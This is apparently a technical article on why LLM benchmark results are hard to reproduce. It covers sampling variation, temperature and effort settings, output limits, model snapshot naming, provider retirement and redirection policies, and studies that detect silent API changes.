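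The figures are only a rough guide for two other reasons. The version of GPT-4o mini named in the study is missing from OpenAI's list of models. Llama's answers also differed at temperature 0 even though it ran one request at a time with fixed seeds. Thinking Machines' explanation doesn't account for those differences, so something else must have varied between runs.

Scores vary less than the wording of responses, because many differently worded responses contain the same answer, but the variation is still large enough to matter. In Grayzel's test of graders, GPT-OSS-120B's best run was more than 2 points above its average. Nicholson cites work by Atil and colleagues that found that accuracy differed between runs even at supposedly deterministic settings, with large gaps between the best and worst runs.

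Suppose a model always gives the same answer to 178 of GPQA Diamond's 198 questions and has a 50% chance of getting each of the other 20 right. The scores of two runs with the same settings would then differ by at least four questions, or 2 percentage points, about a quarter of the time.

Temperature seems to have little effect on scores within the usual range. Neither Epoch AI's runs of gpt-oss nor Wang and colleagues' attempt to imitate chatbot websites showed a clear effect, though it could be larger on other tasks or at high temperatures. At temperatures well above 1, a model picks unlikely tokens much more often, and a long chain of reasoning has many chances to go wrong.

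### What a single run at temperature 0 hides

Suppose a model answers multiple-choice questions with a single letter, and on one question it gives the right letter a probability of 55% and a wrong letter 45%. At temperature 0, it gets the question right every time. If the probabilities were reversed, it would get the question wrong every time. Repeated runs at temperature 1 would give average scores close to 55% and 45%, which reflect the model's uncertainty in both cases.

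When a model's answers to a question vary between runs, a run at temperature 0 measures how often the right answer is the model's first choice. The average of several runs at the default temperature estimates how often someone who asks once will get the right answer, which is usually closer to what a benchmark is meant to measure. Results at temperature 0 are harder to interpret when a model reasons before it answers, because taking the most likely token at each step does not always lead to the most likely final answer.

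Repeating the test at temperature 0 can make the score look more certain than it is. Five runs may be nearly identical even if the model was close to choosing differently on many questions. Thinking Machines' fix would reduce the spread between runs to exactly zero, but the outcome of each near tie would still depend on rounding, and a different GPU could settle some of them the other way. The uncertainty from having a limited number of questions would not shrink.

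For the model under test, several runs at the default setting are therefore usually more informative than one at temperature 0. Temperature 0 is more useful for a grader, because it reduces the noise that the grader adds to the score. The team can still grade a sample of answers several times at the default temperature. If the grade for an answer keeps changing, a person should probably check it.

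### Models that no longer accept a temperature

Anthropic restricted these controls in stages. It first stopped customers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 from setting temperature together with top_p, which limits the choice to the most likely tokens. According to Anthropic, the later Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 return an error if a request sets either control to anything but the default.

OpenAI also restricts temperature on its reasoning models. A developer quoted in another forum thread, *GPT-5 models*, tried to set a GPT-5 model's temperature to 0.2 and got an error message that only the default of 1 was supported. For the GPT-6 family, OpenAI tells customers to remove temperature, top_p and log probabilities from their requests unless they have turned reasoning off. Customers cannot turn reasoning off in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, so they can never adjust the temperature of those models.

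| Model | Custom temperature | Default effort in the API |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No | Medium |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | Only with reasoning off | Medium |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Yes | High |
| Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | No | High |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | No | High |

Even where a custom temperature still works, it can have side effects. According to Anthropic's *Release notes* for 3 November 2026, text from Claude Sonnet 4.6 carries a watermark, but the watermark may be missing when a request uses a custom temperature. Comparing two temperatures on this model may therefore also mean comparing watermarked with unwatermarked text.

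Losing log probabilities affects some research designs more than losing the temperature setting. For example, a cascade that relies on log probabilities cannot start with GPT-6 Astra. Scripts that request several answers at once may also fail, because OpenAI's newer models reject the `n` setting, which controls the number of answers, even when its value is 1. Each repeat then needs its own request.

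OpenRouter ignores the temperature setting for Claude Opus 4.7 and lets the request succeed, so the researcher gets no error to show that the setting doesn't work. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* describes the same behaviour for Claude Sonnet 5. Researchers who used either model through OpenRouter could unknowingly report a temperature of 0 that was never applied, and nothing in the paper would reveal the mistake.

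Until 22 June 2026, OpenRouter ignored its `reasoning.effort` setting for Claude 4.6 and newer models, although its `verbosity` setting did change the effort. A study that used only `reasoning.effort` to compare low and high effort before that date compared two runs at the same effort, so any difference between them was noise.

Researchers can check whether settings are working with a few requests. If low and high effort use about the same number of tokens on the same hard questions, the effort setting is probably not reaching the model. To test temperature, they can set it to 0 and ask the model 20 times for a random number between 1 and 1,000. Widely spread answers suggest that the setting had no effect.

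### How reasoning effort changes the score

Effort, unlike temperature, is part of the model's input. Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* explains that the model receives the effort level alongside the prompt and has been trained how to behave at each level. Changing the level does not change the weights. In one example, the same prompt produced about seven times as many tokens at high effort as at a lower level.

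The extra tokens can raise the score a lot. *Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform* (Martin, 2026), an article published by Anthropic, gives results for FrontierCode Diamond, a set of 50 difficult coding tasks, and Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. The last column of the table shows the extra cost divided by the gain in accuracy.

| Model and benchmark | Low effort | Maximum effort | Cost of each extra success |
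|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, FrontierCode Diamond | 11.5% at $5.35 per task | 30.9% at $19.00 per task | about $70 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, Humanity's Last Exam | 53% at $0.30 per question | 61% at $2.23 per question | about $24 |

A paper that tested Claude Fable 5 only at low effort would report barely a third of the coding score the model can reach. This difference is larger than the gaps between many competing models.

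The gains from more reasoning effort usually shrink at the highest settings. On Humanity's Last Exam, the final step to maximum effort added about half a point and raised the cost by 46%. Martin notes that this gain is within the variation between runs, so it may not be real. If it is, each extra correct answer cost about $140.

On some benchmarks, lowering effort hardly changes accuracy. On LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks, switching Claude Opus 5.5 to low effort, along with other changes, cut thinking tokens by about 84% and moved accuracy by less than a percentage point. The cost fell by about 67%, partly because of caching and batch processing. More effort can even make answers worse. Anthropic's *Effort* warns that maximum effort can lead Claude Opus 4.7 to overthink some tasks, including those that require structured output.

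Because of these differences, it is worth giving the model the same 100 random questions at several effort levels before the full run. If accuracy is still rising at the highest level, the score probably underestimates what the model could do with more reasoning. If accuracy stays flat, a cheaper level may be enough, although 100 questions cannot rule out a difference of a few points.

### Why "high effort" is not a fixed amount

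The same effort level means different things for different models. According to Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 5.5 does a different amount of thinking at a given level than Claude Sonnet 5, and Sonnet 5 at medium effort is comparable to Sonnet 4.6 at high effort. Martin reports a larger shift on CursorBench, a coding benchmark, where Claude Fable 5.1 at low effort matched Claude Fable 5 at high effort for a third of the cost.

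The default effort level can also change between model versions. When a request doesn't specify a level, Claude Opus 5 uses high effort, but Opus 5.5 uses medium, according to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*. Opus 5.5 also tends to think more than Opus 5 at the same level. If a researcher updates only the model name in a script, the lower default reduces the amount of thinking, while the new model's tendency to think more at each level increases it. These effects may not cancel out, so a change in the score could come from the amount of thinking as well as from the model's ability.

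The default effort level can also depend on the product. Anthropic's *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code* gives extra high as the default for that model in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, whereas the API default is high. Two teams that test the model with default settings, one through Claude Code and the other through the API, would therefore use different effort levels.

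Scripts should always set the effort explicitly and log how many output tokens each answer used. Token counts are a better basis for comparing effort than level names, but models differ in how much they achieve with each token and in how they split text into tokens. If two models get the same score but one uses three times as many tokens, the published results should show that.

Studies of earlier models often compared a model's scores with and without reasoning, but users can't turn reasoning off in GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5. The closest setting to no reasoning is low effort, at which these models may still reason about hard questions.

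Old settings and prompts can also lower a new model's score. Martin describes a test in which Anthropic moved a customer support benchmark from Claude Opus 4.8 to Opus 5.5 with six outdated prompts. One contained a retired thinking setting, so the API rejected every request in one part of the benchmark. Another told the model to reason in a written scratchpad, and on three support tickets Opus 5.5 wrote a tool call inside its reasoning instead of making it. Removing the outdated parts raised accuracy by about 2 points on average. Many benchmarks still tell models to think step by step, so a team that reuses one should check whether the instruction still helps.

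### Output limits that cut answers short

Higher effort also makes an answer more likely to reach the output limit, because reasoning counts towards the limit. A limit that worked well at low effort can therefore make high effort look worse than it is.

Suppose a model scores 75% at medium effort, with no answers cut short. At maximum effort it would score 80% if it could finish every answer, but 15% of its answers reach the limit, and half of those would have been right. If the script marks them all as wrong, the score falls to 72.5%, and the researcher may conclude that extra reasoning hurts accuracy. If the script leaves them out, the score is about 85%, which is too high because the answers that reach the limit tend to be those to the hardest questions.

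OpenAI's *Reasoning models* recommends allowing at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output when starting to use these models. Anthropic suggests starting at 64,000 for Claude Opus 5 at its two highest effort levels. For Claude Sonnet 5.5 working as a coding agent, it recommends the model's maximum of 128,000. Customers pay for the tokens the model generates, not for the limit, so a higher limit adds no cost to answers that would have fitted within a lower one.

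If some answers still reach the output limit, the team can rerun those questions with a higher limit. It should keep every answer that finished the first time, right or wrong, because rerunning only the wrong ones would give the model extra chances and inflate the score. If the limit is already the highest the model allows, it is reasonable to count an unfinished answer as a failure, since a user would not have received an answer either. The paper should still report the number of unfinished answers at each effort level, so that readers can tell them apart from wrong ones.

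## Version names, fixed snapshots and retirement dates

Even a team that has logged every setting can repeat its run only if the model name still refers to the same model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have some names that they intend to keep fixed and others that they move to newer versions. They differ in what they promise about the fixed names and in how they retire old models.

### What a name promises

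| Provider | Names meant to stay fixed | What the provider promises | Names that can move |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | `gpt-4o-2024-08-06` | Consistent performance and behaviour | `chat-latest`, `gpt-5.6` |
| Anthropic | `claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929`, `claude-sonnet-4-6` | The same weights and configuration, though the software around the model can change | `claude-sonnet-4-5` |
| Google | `gemini-3.6-flash` | The model "usually" doesn't change | `gemini-flash-latest` |

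Anthropic makes the most specific promise. Before the Claude 4.6 generation, its snapshots had a date in the name, and a shorter name without the date was an alias. From 4.6 on, the names have no date, but each name still refers to one fixed snapshot. Anthropic says it releases any update under a new name, and calls it a common misconception that these newer names move to the latest version.

A date matters most when a model has more than one snapshot. Anthropic released two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, dated 20 June and 22 October 2024. If a paper gives only the name "Claude 3.5 Sonnet", readers can't tell which version it tested.

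Anthropic promises not to update the "weights or configuration" behind a version name, but it doesn't define "configuration". The promise covers the model itself but not the software around it. If a stable model starts behaving differently, Anthropic considers an update to that software the most likely cause.

OpenAI describes snapshots as a way to keep a model's performance and behaviour consistent. This description is vaguer than Anthropic's promise, although it sounds broader. OpenAI doesn't specify whether the weights, the serving software and the safety filters all stay the same. It does at least allow repairs under the same name. In March 2026, eight days after releasing GPT-5.4, OpenAI fixed a bug in how the model handled images and kept the name.

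It is less clear whether `gpt-6-astra` is a fixed snapshot or an alias. In October 2026, GPT-6 Astra's page listed only that name, under a heading that covers both. The page also gave it as the model's default snapshot, so OpenAI presumably means it to be fixed. But OpenAI has no rule like Anthropic's that an undated name never switches to a different snapshot, and several of its older undated names were aliases. For instance, `gpt-4` pointed to `gpt-4-0613` when OpenAI announced its retirement. If OpenAI releases a dated version of Astra, `gpt-6-astra` could become an alias too. A team that uses the model now cannot choose a more specific name, so it should record the dates of its run.

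OpenAI also uses the word "snapshot" for names whose underlying model changes. Its changelog calls `chat-latest` a snapshot, although OpenAI announced a release or update under that name on 5 May, 28 May, 24 June and 6 August 2026, and again in October. OpenAI described it in June as the latest "Instant" model in ChatGPT, and in August as the latest model available to Plus and Pro subscribers. The underlying model can change even when the name includes a version number. OpenAI released `gpt-5.3-chat-latest` on 3 March 2026 and pointed it at a newer model on 16 March.

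Google sorts its models into four kinds. Stable models "usually don't change", and Google recommends them for most finished products. Preview models may be withdrawn with two weeks' notice. Names with "latest" switch to each new release, and Google emails a warning two weeks ahead only if the change could break customers' software. Experimental models come with no promise of stability. A stable name is the best of the four for a benchmark, but "usually" is a weak guarantee, and Google doesn't explain the exceptions.

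Even a date in a Google model's name has not always meant a fixed version. Google released `gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25` on 4 April 2025. On 6 May it released a new version, dated 05-06, and pointed the old name at it. On 26 June it redirected both names to the stable `gemini-2.5-pro`. Anyone who used the first name from early April to the end of June tested three versions, while the date in their script stayed the same. Google announced each change in its changelog.

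### How long models stay available

A deprecated model still works, but its provider plans to retire it. The table shows this process for nine models, using dates from OpenAI, Anthropic's *Model deprecations* and Google's release notes. For the Google models, the end date is when Google began or will begin sending requests to a different model.

| Model | Version date | Notice given | End date | Length of notice | Time available |
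|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (`gpt-4-0613`) | 13 June 2023 | 22 April 2026 | 23 October 2026 | 6 months | 40 months |
| GPT-4o (`gpt-4o-2024-08-06`) | 6 August 2024 | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 3 months | 29 months |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 3 months | 21 months |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 | 6 months | 16 months |
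| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 5 June 2026 | 5 August 2026 | 61 days | 12 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 30 September 2026 | 30 November 2026 | 61 days | 14 months |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17 June 2025 | 2 November 2026 | 1 December 2026 | 29 days | 17 months |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 13 August 2026 | 8 October 2026 | 8 October 2026 | None | 8 weeks |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13 October 2026 | 1 December 2026 | 15 December 2026 | 14 days | 9 weeks |

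OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models and at least three months' notice for specialised ones, such as its coding and chat variants. Preview models may get as little as two weeks. OpenAI may give less notice if safety or compliance requires it.

OpenAI promises six months' notice before it retires a generally available model. It gave that much for GPT-5 and o3, which both shut down on 11 December 2026 along with their variants. It gave only three months for GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, announcing on 14 October 2026 that they would retire on 14 January 2027. Its list of retirements gives no safety or compliance reason.

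Many benchmarks still use these four older models for supporting tasks such as grading. Almeida and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to grade all 14 models on their search benchmark. After 14 January, a team that wants to add a fifteenth model will have to use another grader, unless it can arrange special access. If it changes graders, it will also have to regrade the original 14 models' answers, if it can get them, or accept that part of any difference in scores may come from the grader.

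Anthropic promises only 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. Since December 2025 it has given between 60 and 62 days each time, whereas in January 2025 it gave Claude 2 customers six months. It also publishes an earliest retirement date for each active model, usually a year after release. Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, should stay available until at least 9 November 2027. Anthropic calls these dates tentative, but they let a team compare candidates by expected lifetime before it starts a benchmark. Claude Haiku 4.5 passed its earliest date in October 2026 and was still active in early December.

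Anthropic's retirement dates apply to the services it operates, while Amazon Bedrock and Google's service for Claude models set their own. A snapshot may therefore remain available on those platforms after it leaves Anthropic's API, or be retired there sooner. A team that switches endpoints mid-study should first check that the two give similar results.

Google says that Google Cloud, its platform for businesses, announces a stable model's retirement date only after releasing the next stable version. A month before the retirement date, it stops accepting new users of the old model. This especially hurts replication, because the original team can use the model until the last day, while a laboratory that has just read the paper may already be too late. Google similarly limited the Gemini 2.5 models on its Gemini API to previous users on 18 September 2026. It said at the time that the models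 were not deprecated and would stay available until further notice. Six weeks later, it announced the retirement of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Published retirement dates can also change or conflict. On 14 September 2026, Google postponed the retirement of Gemini 2.5 Flash Image from 2 October 2026 to 15 March 2027, according to its *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Deprecations* listed two shutdown dates for `gpt-4-1106-preview`, one in March and one in October. OpenAI's API now includes a model's shutdown date, if it has one, in the model list it returns, so a script can check the date before every run.

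A model can also remain available after the settings and tools used in the original study are gone. Anthropic removed the temperature setting from its API version of 21 October 2026, and requests that include it fail under that version. To repeat a run of Claude Sonnet 4.6 at temperature 0, a script has to specify both the model and an older API version. OpenAI scheduled its evaluation platform, where some customers kept their tests and graders, to shut down on 30 November 2026.

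### When an old name leads to a different model

A request to a retired Claude model fails with an error, and OpenAI's standard API also stops accepting requests for a model after OpenAI shuts it down. This is inconvenient but safe, because the researcher can't mistake an error for a result.

Google increasingly sends such requests to a newer model instead. On 8 October 2026, Google announced that requests to `gemini-3.7-flash` now went to Gemini 3.8 Flash, and requests to `gemini-3.5-flash` to Gemini 3.6 Flash. Google had given no earlier warning of either change in its changelog. Both names belonged to generally available models, which Google recommends for finished products.

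The substitute can be a very different model. Since 1 December, requests to `gemini-2.5-pro` have gone to Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which republishes Google's changelog. A team that reruns its Gemini 2.5 Pro benchmark this month may get a full set of answers and a plausible score, but they will come from a model of a newer generation and a different line. If the score is higher, the team could easily conclude that Gemini 2.5 Pro had improved.

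Some scripts will fail because Gemini 3.8 Flash no longer accepts certain old settings. In a benchmark, this is helpful because the error shows that the model has changed. Scripts that don't use those settings will keep running on the new model without an error.

Google released Gemini 4 Argon as its most capable model on 13 October 2026, deprecated it on 1 December, and will send its requests to Gemini 4 Carbon from 15 December, only nine weeks after Argon's release. Both models accept the same kind of request, so scripts should keep working, and a long benchmark that began on Argon in early December could finish on Carbon without logging an error. The price per token is also the same, but Google warns that Carbon can use more thinking tokens on complex tasks, which may raise cost and response time.

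Redirection often helps product developers because their software keeps running. Google announces these changes, but for a researcher who misses the announcement, the effect is the same as an undisclosed change. Google also redirected the names of older previews. When it shut down Gemini 3 Pro Preview on 9 March 2026, after 11 days' notice, the old name began to point to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

### Notice periods and the time it takes to publish

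OpenAI's six-month notice is almost exactly as long as the 180 days that Gringras and Salahshoor allowed between test and publication. The shorter notices in the table above are all well under 180 days.

Suppose a team tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 29 September 2026, the day before Anthropic announced its retirement. If the paper came out 180 days later, on 28 March 2027, the model would have been unavailable for almost four months. If peer reviewers asked for an extra experiment on the model in January, the team would be unable to run it. At the same pace, a team that tested GPT-5 just before its retirement was announced in June 2026 could publish in early December, leaving readers only a few days to check the results.

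These are bad cases because the tests took place just before the notice. A team that had tested Sonnet 4.5 in its first month would have had more than a year. But the eighteen-month lag in recent medical studies suggests that many teams start much later or take much longer. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all were or will be available for less than eighteen months. If the lag stays the same, a typical medical study that relies on such models will describe models its readers can no longer use.

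When two models suit the claim equally well, a later retirement date is a good reason to prefer one. A team starting in December 2026 could expect at least eleven months from Claude Fable 5.2 but only seven weeks from Claude Opus 4.5, which retires on 22 January. Anthropic has deprecated most models about a year after release, so a ten-month-old model is a risky choice for a slow project.

### The retirement of Codex in 2023

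Codex, a family of OpenAI models that wrote computer code, was an early example of how a retirement can disrupt research. Its strongest model, `code-davinci-002`, was popular with academic researchers partly because it was free during its trial period. On 20 March 2023, OpenAI told customers that it would stop supporting Codex three days later, and suggested GPT-3.5 Turbo as a replacement.

Many studies had used Codex for work that had little to do with programming. Denny Zhou and colleagues at Google, for instance, had used it to demonstrate least-to-most prompting, a method that breaks a problem into easier steps. With it, the Codex model `code-davinci-002` solved at least 99% of SCAN, a test of turning commands into sequences of actions, compared with 16% when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning.

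The shutdown did not make such results wrong, but it prevented further experiments on the same model. Someone who suspected that the gap depended on the wording of the prompt could no longer test other wordings, and someone with a new method could not test it on that model. Running the new method on GPT-3.5 Turbo and comparing the score with the published one would mix the effect of the method with the effect of the model. The only way to separate the two was to run both methods on a newer model, which costs more and answers a slightly different question.

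That week, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that OpenAI's policy hindered reproducible research. After the criticism, OpenAI let researchers apply for continued access. This helped the researchers it approved, but it also let OpenAI decide who could check published work about its model.

OpenAI now gives much more than three days' notice. This gives researchers time to finish planned experiments, but it does little to help a reader who first doubts a result two years after publication.

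### Losing access without notice

Notice periods apply only to planned retirements. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, as Lawfare reported in October. Judging by Anthropic's release dates, these were Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which had come out three days before the order. The withdrawn models became available again on 1 July, after 19 days.

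No schedule could have warned researchers about this. A single run of a few thousand questions takes hours, so few teams would have lost one halfway through. But studies that measure a model daily or weekly would have had a gap of almost three weeks in their data, and teams with a June deadline had to wait or switch to a weaker model. Switching would have been a serious problem for any claim that models cannot yet do something, because the strongest Claude models were missing.

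The withdrawal also makes "the best model available at the time" harder to interpret. A paper whose tests ran on 20 June 2026 could reasonably leave out Claude Fable 5, but a reader who looks up the model's release date would think the authors had overlooked it. Such a paper should state the exact test dates and why the model is missing.

This episode shows that a model can become unavailable within days of its release, when researchers have had the least time to test it. A single case doesn't show how often governments will interrupt access in future, but completing the main run soon after the pilot is an easy precaution.

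### Why providers retire models, and access for research

Anthropic retires old models to free capacity for new ones. Haggstrom's *On model weight preservation* quotes the company's explanation that the cost and complexity of keeping models available grow roughly in line with their number. Much of this is due to hardware, because a server has to keep even a rarely used model's weights in memory to answer quickly, and small batches of requests use the chips inefficiently. OpenAI's stated reasons for retiring models are declining use, reliability and the wish to make its range easier to choose from. Google gave capacity as its reason for restricting the Gemini 2.5 models.

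Researchers want longer access to models to check published results, extend a study with new questions and compare old models with new ones under the same conditions. Anthropic agrees at least in part, and lists the loss of models for "ongoing and comparative studies" among the downsides of retirement, along with risks to safety and to the welfare of the models.

The cost argument is strong for a service that answers at any moment, but weaker for research, since most benchmarks can run in batches. If a provider loaded an old model for one week every three months and processed all the waiting requests, it would need the hardware for about four weeks a year. The cost would not be trivial, because the provider would still have to maintain old software and safety filters, but it would be much lower than for permanent service. Researchers who test agents would gain less, but the arrangement would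 be enough to check most published scores on single questions.

Providers' current options are more limited. OpenAI may sell some customers dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown date, but it publishes no price and refers them to its sales team. That could suit a company with an important product, but probably not a small research group that wants to repeat 3,000 calls.

Anthropic has promised to keep the weights of all its publicly released models, and of models with significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. When it deprecates a model, it also interviews the model and writes a report on its deployment. Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first to go through the full process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

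Keeping the weights is valuable because deleting them cannot be undone. Anthropic hopes to make past models publicly available again but has set no date. Until then, Anthropic can rerun an old experiment on a retired model, while outside researchers depend on whatever access it grants them. A model that did return would run on the software and filters in use when it returned, so researchers would still have to check whether it gave the same answers as before, even though its weights had not changed.

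## Evidence that models change behind an unchanged name

The best-known evidence that language models change over time comes from comparing versions that OpenAI openly offered as separate models, so it does not show undisclosed changes, though people often cite it as proof of them. Better evidence comes from researchers who sent the same requests to the same endpoints for weeks or months, and from providers' own accounts of faults. Researchers know much less about how much such changes affect benchmark scores.

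### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. One task was to decide whether a number was prime. The paper first reported that GPT-4's accuracy had fallen from 97.6% to 2.4%, and many readers concluded that the model had got worse.

All 500 numbers in this test were prime, so a model could get full marks by always answering "yes". Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed this out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* and gave the same snapshots 500 composite numbers. GPT-4's March snapshot nearly always called a number prime, while its June snapshot nearly always called it composite. Even when a model listed all the divisors it needed to try, it usually answered without doing the divisions.

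Narayanan and Kapoor argued that the paper showed a change in GPT-4's behaviour but not a loss of ability. Developers regularly adjust how a model responds through fine-tuning, a fairly cheap extra round of training, and this can greatly change its answers while leaving most of its abilities intact. The paper's coding test had a similar weakness. The June snapshot added text around its code, and the test counted this as a failure without checking whether the code was correct.

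Chen and colleagues then revised the paper and added 500 composite numbers. On the mixed set, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. A model that labeled every number composite would get 50%, and the June snapshot labeled about 99% of them composite.

The revised results also complicate the reply. If the results for the primes stayed the same, the March snapshot got about 70% of the composites right, so it was not simply guessing "prime". The two tests probably gave different results because they used different composites. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from a range in which more than half of the composites are even. Narayanan and Kapoor used only products of two primes and left out any number with a factor below 30. The March snapshot could apparently recognise only the easier composites.

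Much of the change came from how the snapshots responded to the prompt's instruction to think step by step. The team also tried the prompt without that instruction.

| Snapshot | Accuracy without the instruction | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March | 59.6% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4, June | 51.0% | 51.1% |
| GPT-3.5, March | 50.5% | 49.6% |
| GPT-3.5, June | 60.4% | 76.2% |

With the instruction, GPT-4 wrote an average of 638 characters per answer in March and 4 in June. It had stopped showing its reasoning, and its accuracy fell to what it would have scored by always giving the same answer. GPT-3.5 improved over the same three months. The results do not show whether a different prompt would have made the June snapshot reason again. Either way, the score on a benchmark with a fixed prompt would have dropped by 33 points, but it would have been wrong to conclude that GPT-4 had lost the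 ability to recognise primes.

Run-to-run variation cannot account for changes this large. On a second task, counting numbers with a certain property, 67.6% of GPT-4's final answers differed between March and June. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports that Chen and colleagues also measured how often the same version gave a different answer when asked again, and the rates were 2.8% and 7.0%.

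The study therefore shows that two versions of a model can behave very differently. It doesn't show an undisclosed change, because OpenAI let customers choose between the two snapshots. Only customers who used an alias risked moving from one to the other without changing their script.

The drop was also unusually large. *ChatLog* (2023) sent the same 1,000 questions three times a day to `gpt-3.5-turbo`, a name under which OpenAI said it would update the model. Chen and colleagues describe the resulting shifts on common benchmarks as small, mostly below 5%.

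### Checking the same endpoints every hour

In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues looked directly for undisclosed changes. Every hour for more than four months in 2025, they sent the letter "x" to endpoints from ten providers and recorded the log probabilities for the first token of the answer. A lasting shift in these numbers suggests that the model or the serving system has changed. They flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 of the 189 endpoints they monitored.

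In the table, one endpoint-year means one endpoint watched for a year.

| Provider | Suspected changes | Changes per endpoint-year | Endpoints | Endpoint-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chutes | 11 | 0.8 | 71 | 13.0 |
| Fireworks | 9 | 2.2 | 14 | 4.1 |
| Nebius | 7 | 0.9 | 36 | 8.2 |
| Lambda | 6 | 1.9 | 18 | 3.2 |
| Azure | 2 | 1.3 | 4 | 1.6 |
| Crusoe | 1 | 1.0 | 4 | 1.1 |
| xAI | 1 | 0.4 | 14 | 2.8 |
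| OpenAI | 0 | 0 | 19 | 6.9 |
| Hyperbolic | 0 | 0 | 8 | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |

Endpoints changed an average of 0.86 times a year, or once every 14 months. Some changed much more often, such as Hermes 4 405B on Nebius, which had three suspected changes between August and October.

Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models. Anyone can download these models and keep a fixed copy, but when a customer uses someone else's server, the host can change the software, the hardware or the numerical precision of the weights. Public weights protect a benchmark from these changes only if the researchers run the model themselves or check the host's answers against their own copy.

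The other three changes affected closed models. One was to xAI's Grok 4, and two were on Microsoft's Azure cloud platform, including one to GPT-4o. The study found no changes on OpenAI's own endpoints, one of which served `gpt-4o-2024-08-06`. A model can therefore change at one endpoint while a model with the same or a similar name stays stable at another.

The study flagged no changes on OpenAI's endpoints, and this is probably more than luck. At the average rate of the other nine providers, it would have flagged about seven. But 6.9 endpoint-years is too short to show that changes never happen. If changes occur independently, finding none is still compatible with a rate of up to about 0.43 per endpoint per year, or one every 2.3 years. The uncertainty is larger if one software update can affect many endpoints at once.

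Ristea and Mavroudis collected 37 system fingerprints for one GPT-4o snapshot, but Chauvin and colleagues saw no clear shift in the log probabilities of a GPT-4o snapshot over about six months of 2025. One explanation is that many configuration changes barely affect the answers. We cannot confirm this from the two studies because they covered different periods.

### How reliable the 37 detections are

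Nobody outside the providers knows how many of the 37 suspected changes were real. To avoid false alarms, Chauvin and colleagues flagged a change only if the shift was large in absolute terms and at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's recent average. This high threshold probably kept the number of false alarms low, but it also caused the study to miss smaller changes.

Two of the 37 appeared on both the free and the paid endpoint for the same model, so the number of separate events is slightly lower. At least one change may have been trivial. On a DeepHermes model hosted by Chutes, the token names changed but their probabilities did not, which the team attributes to a superficial change in the tokenizer.

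The team wrote to some of the providers in June and July 2025 about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. These replies neither confirm nor rule out any particular change, but they show that researchers can expect to learn little by asking providers.

The sample leaves out many of the models that benchmark researchers most want to test. The method requires log probabilities, and only 164 of the 710 OpenRouter endpoints that responded returned them. The ten providers do not include Anthropic or Google, and GPT-6 Astra could not have qualified because it does not return log probabilities. OpenAI's clean record therefore applies to older models such as GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and is not evidence about the current flagships.

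The test also uses only the first token of the reply to one very short prompt. It should detect most changes to the weights, but it might miss a setting that shortens long answers.

### A second study, with more frequent changes

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only the text of the answers. It uses prompts for which two possible first tokens are almost tied, so even a small change to the model can alter which one it produces. The team found at least one such prompt on 53 of 93 candidate endpoints and checked those 53 once a day for 23 days. They flagged eight endpoints where the answers shifted and stayed different for at least four days.

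About 15% of the endpoints changed in each study, but the second study lasted only 23 days, while the first followed the average endpoint for nearly three months. The rate in the second study was about 2.4 changes per endpoint per year, almost three times the rate in the first. This does not show that changes became more common, because the studies used different methods and endpoints. The endpoints in the second study were also cheap, at an average of $0.38 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens. Hosts that compete on price may have more reason to adjust their systems, though neither study tested this.

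An endpoint has about a 7% chance of changing at least once during a month-long project at the first study's rate, and about an 18% chance at the second study's rate. A team that uses ten such endpoints for a month could easily see one or two of them change.

One of the eight changes has a public explanation. On 29 January 2026, the hosting company Together AI began sending requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model with twice as many parameters. In *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs*, Chauvin calls this a silent redirect with a public announcement. The company had listed it in its changelog, but requests under the old name kept working, as with Google's redirects. This was disclosed version drift, and it confirms that the method can detect a real swap.

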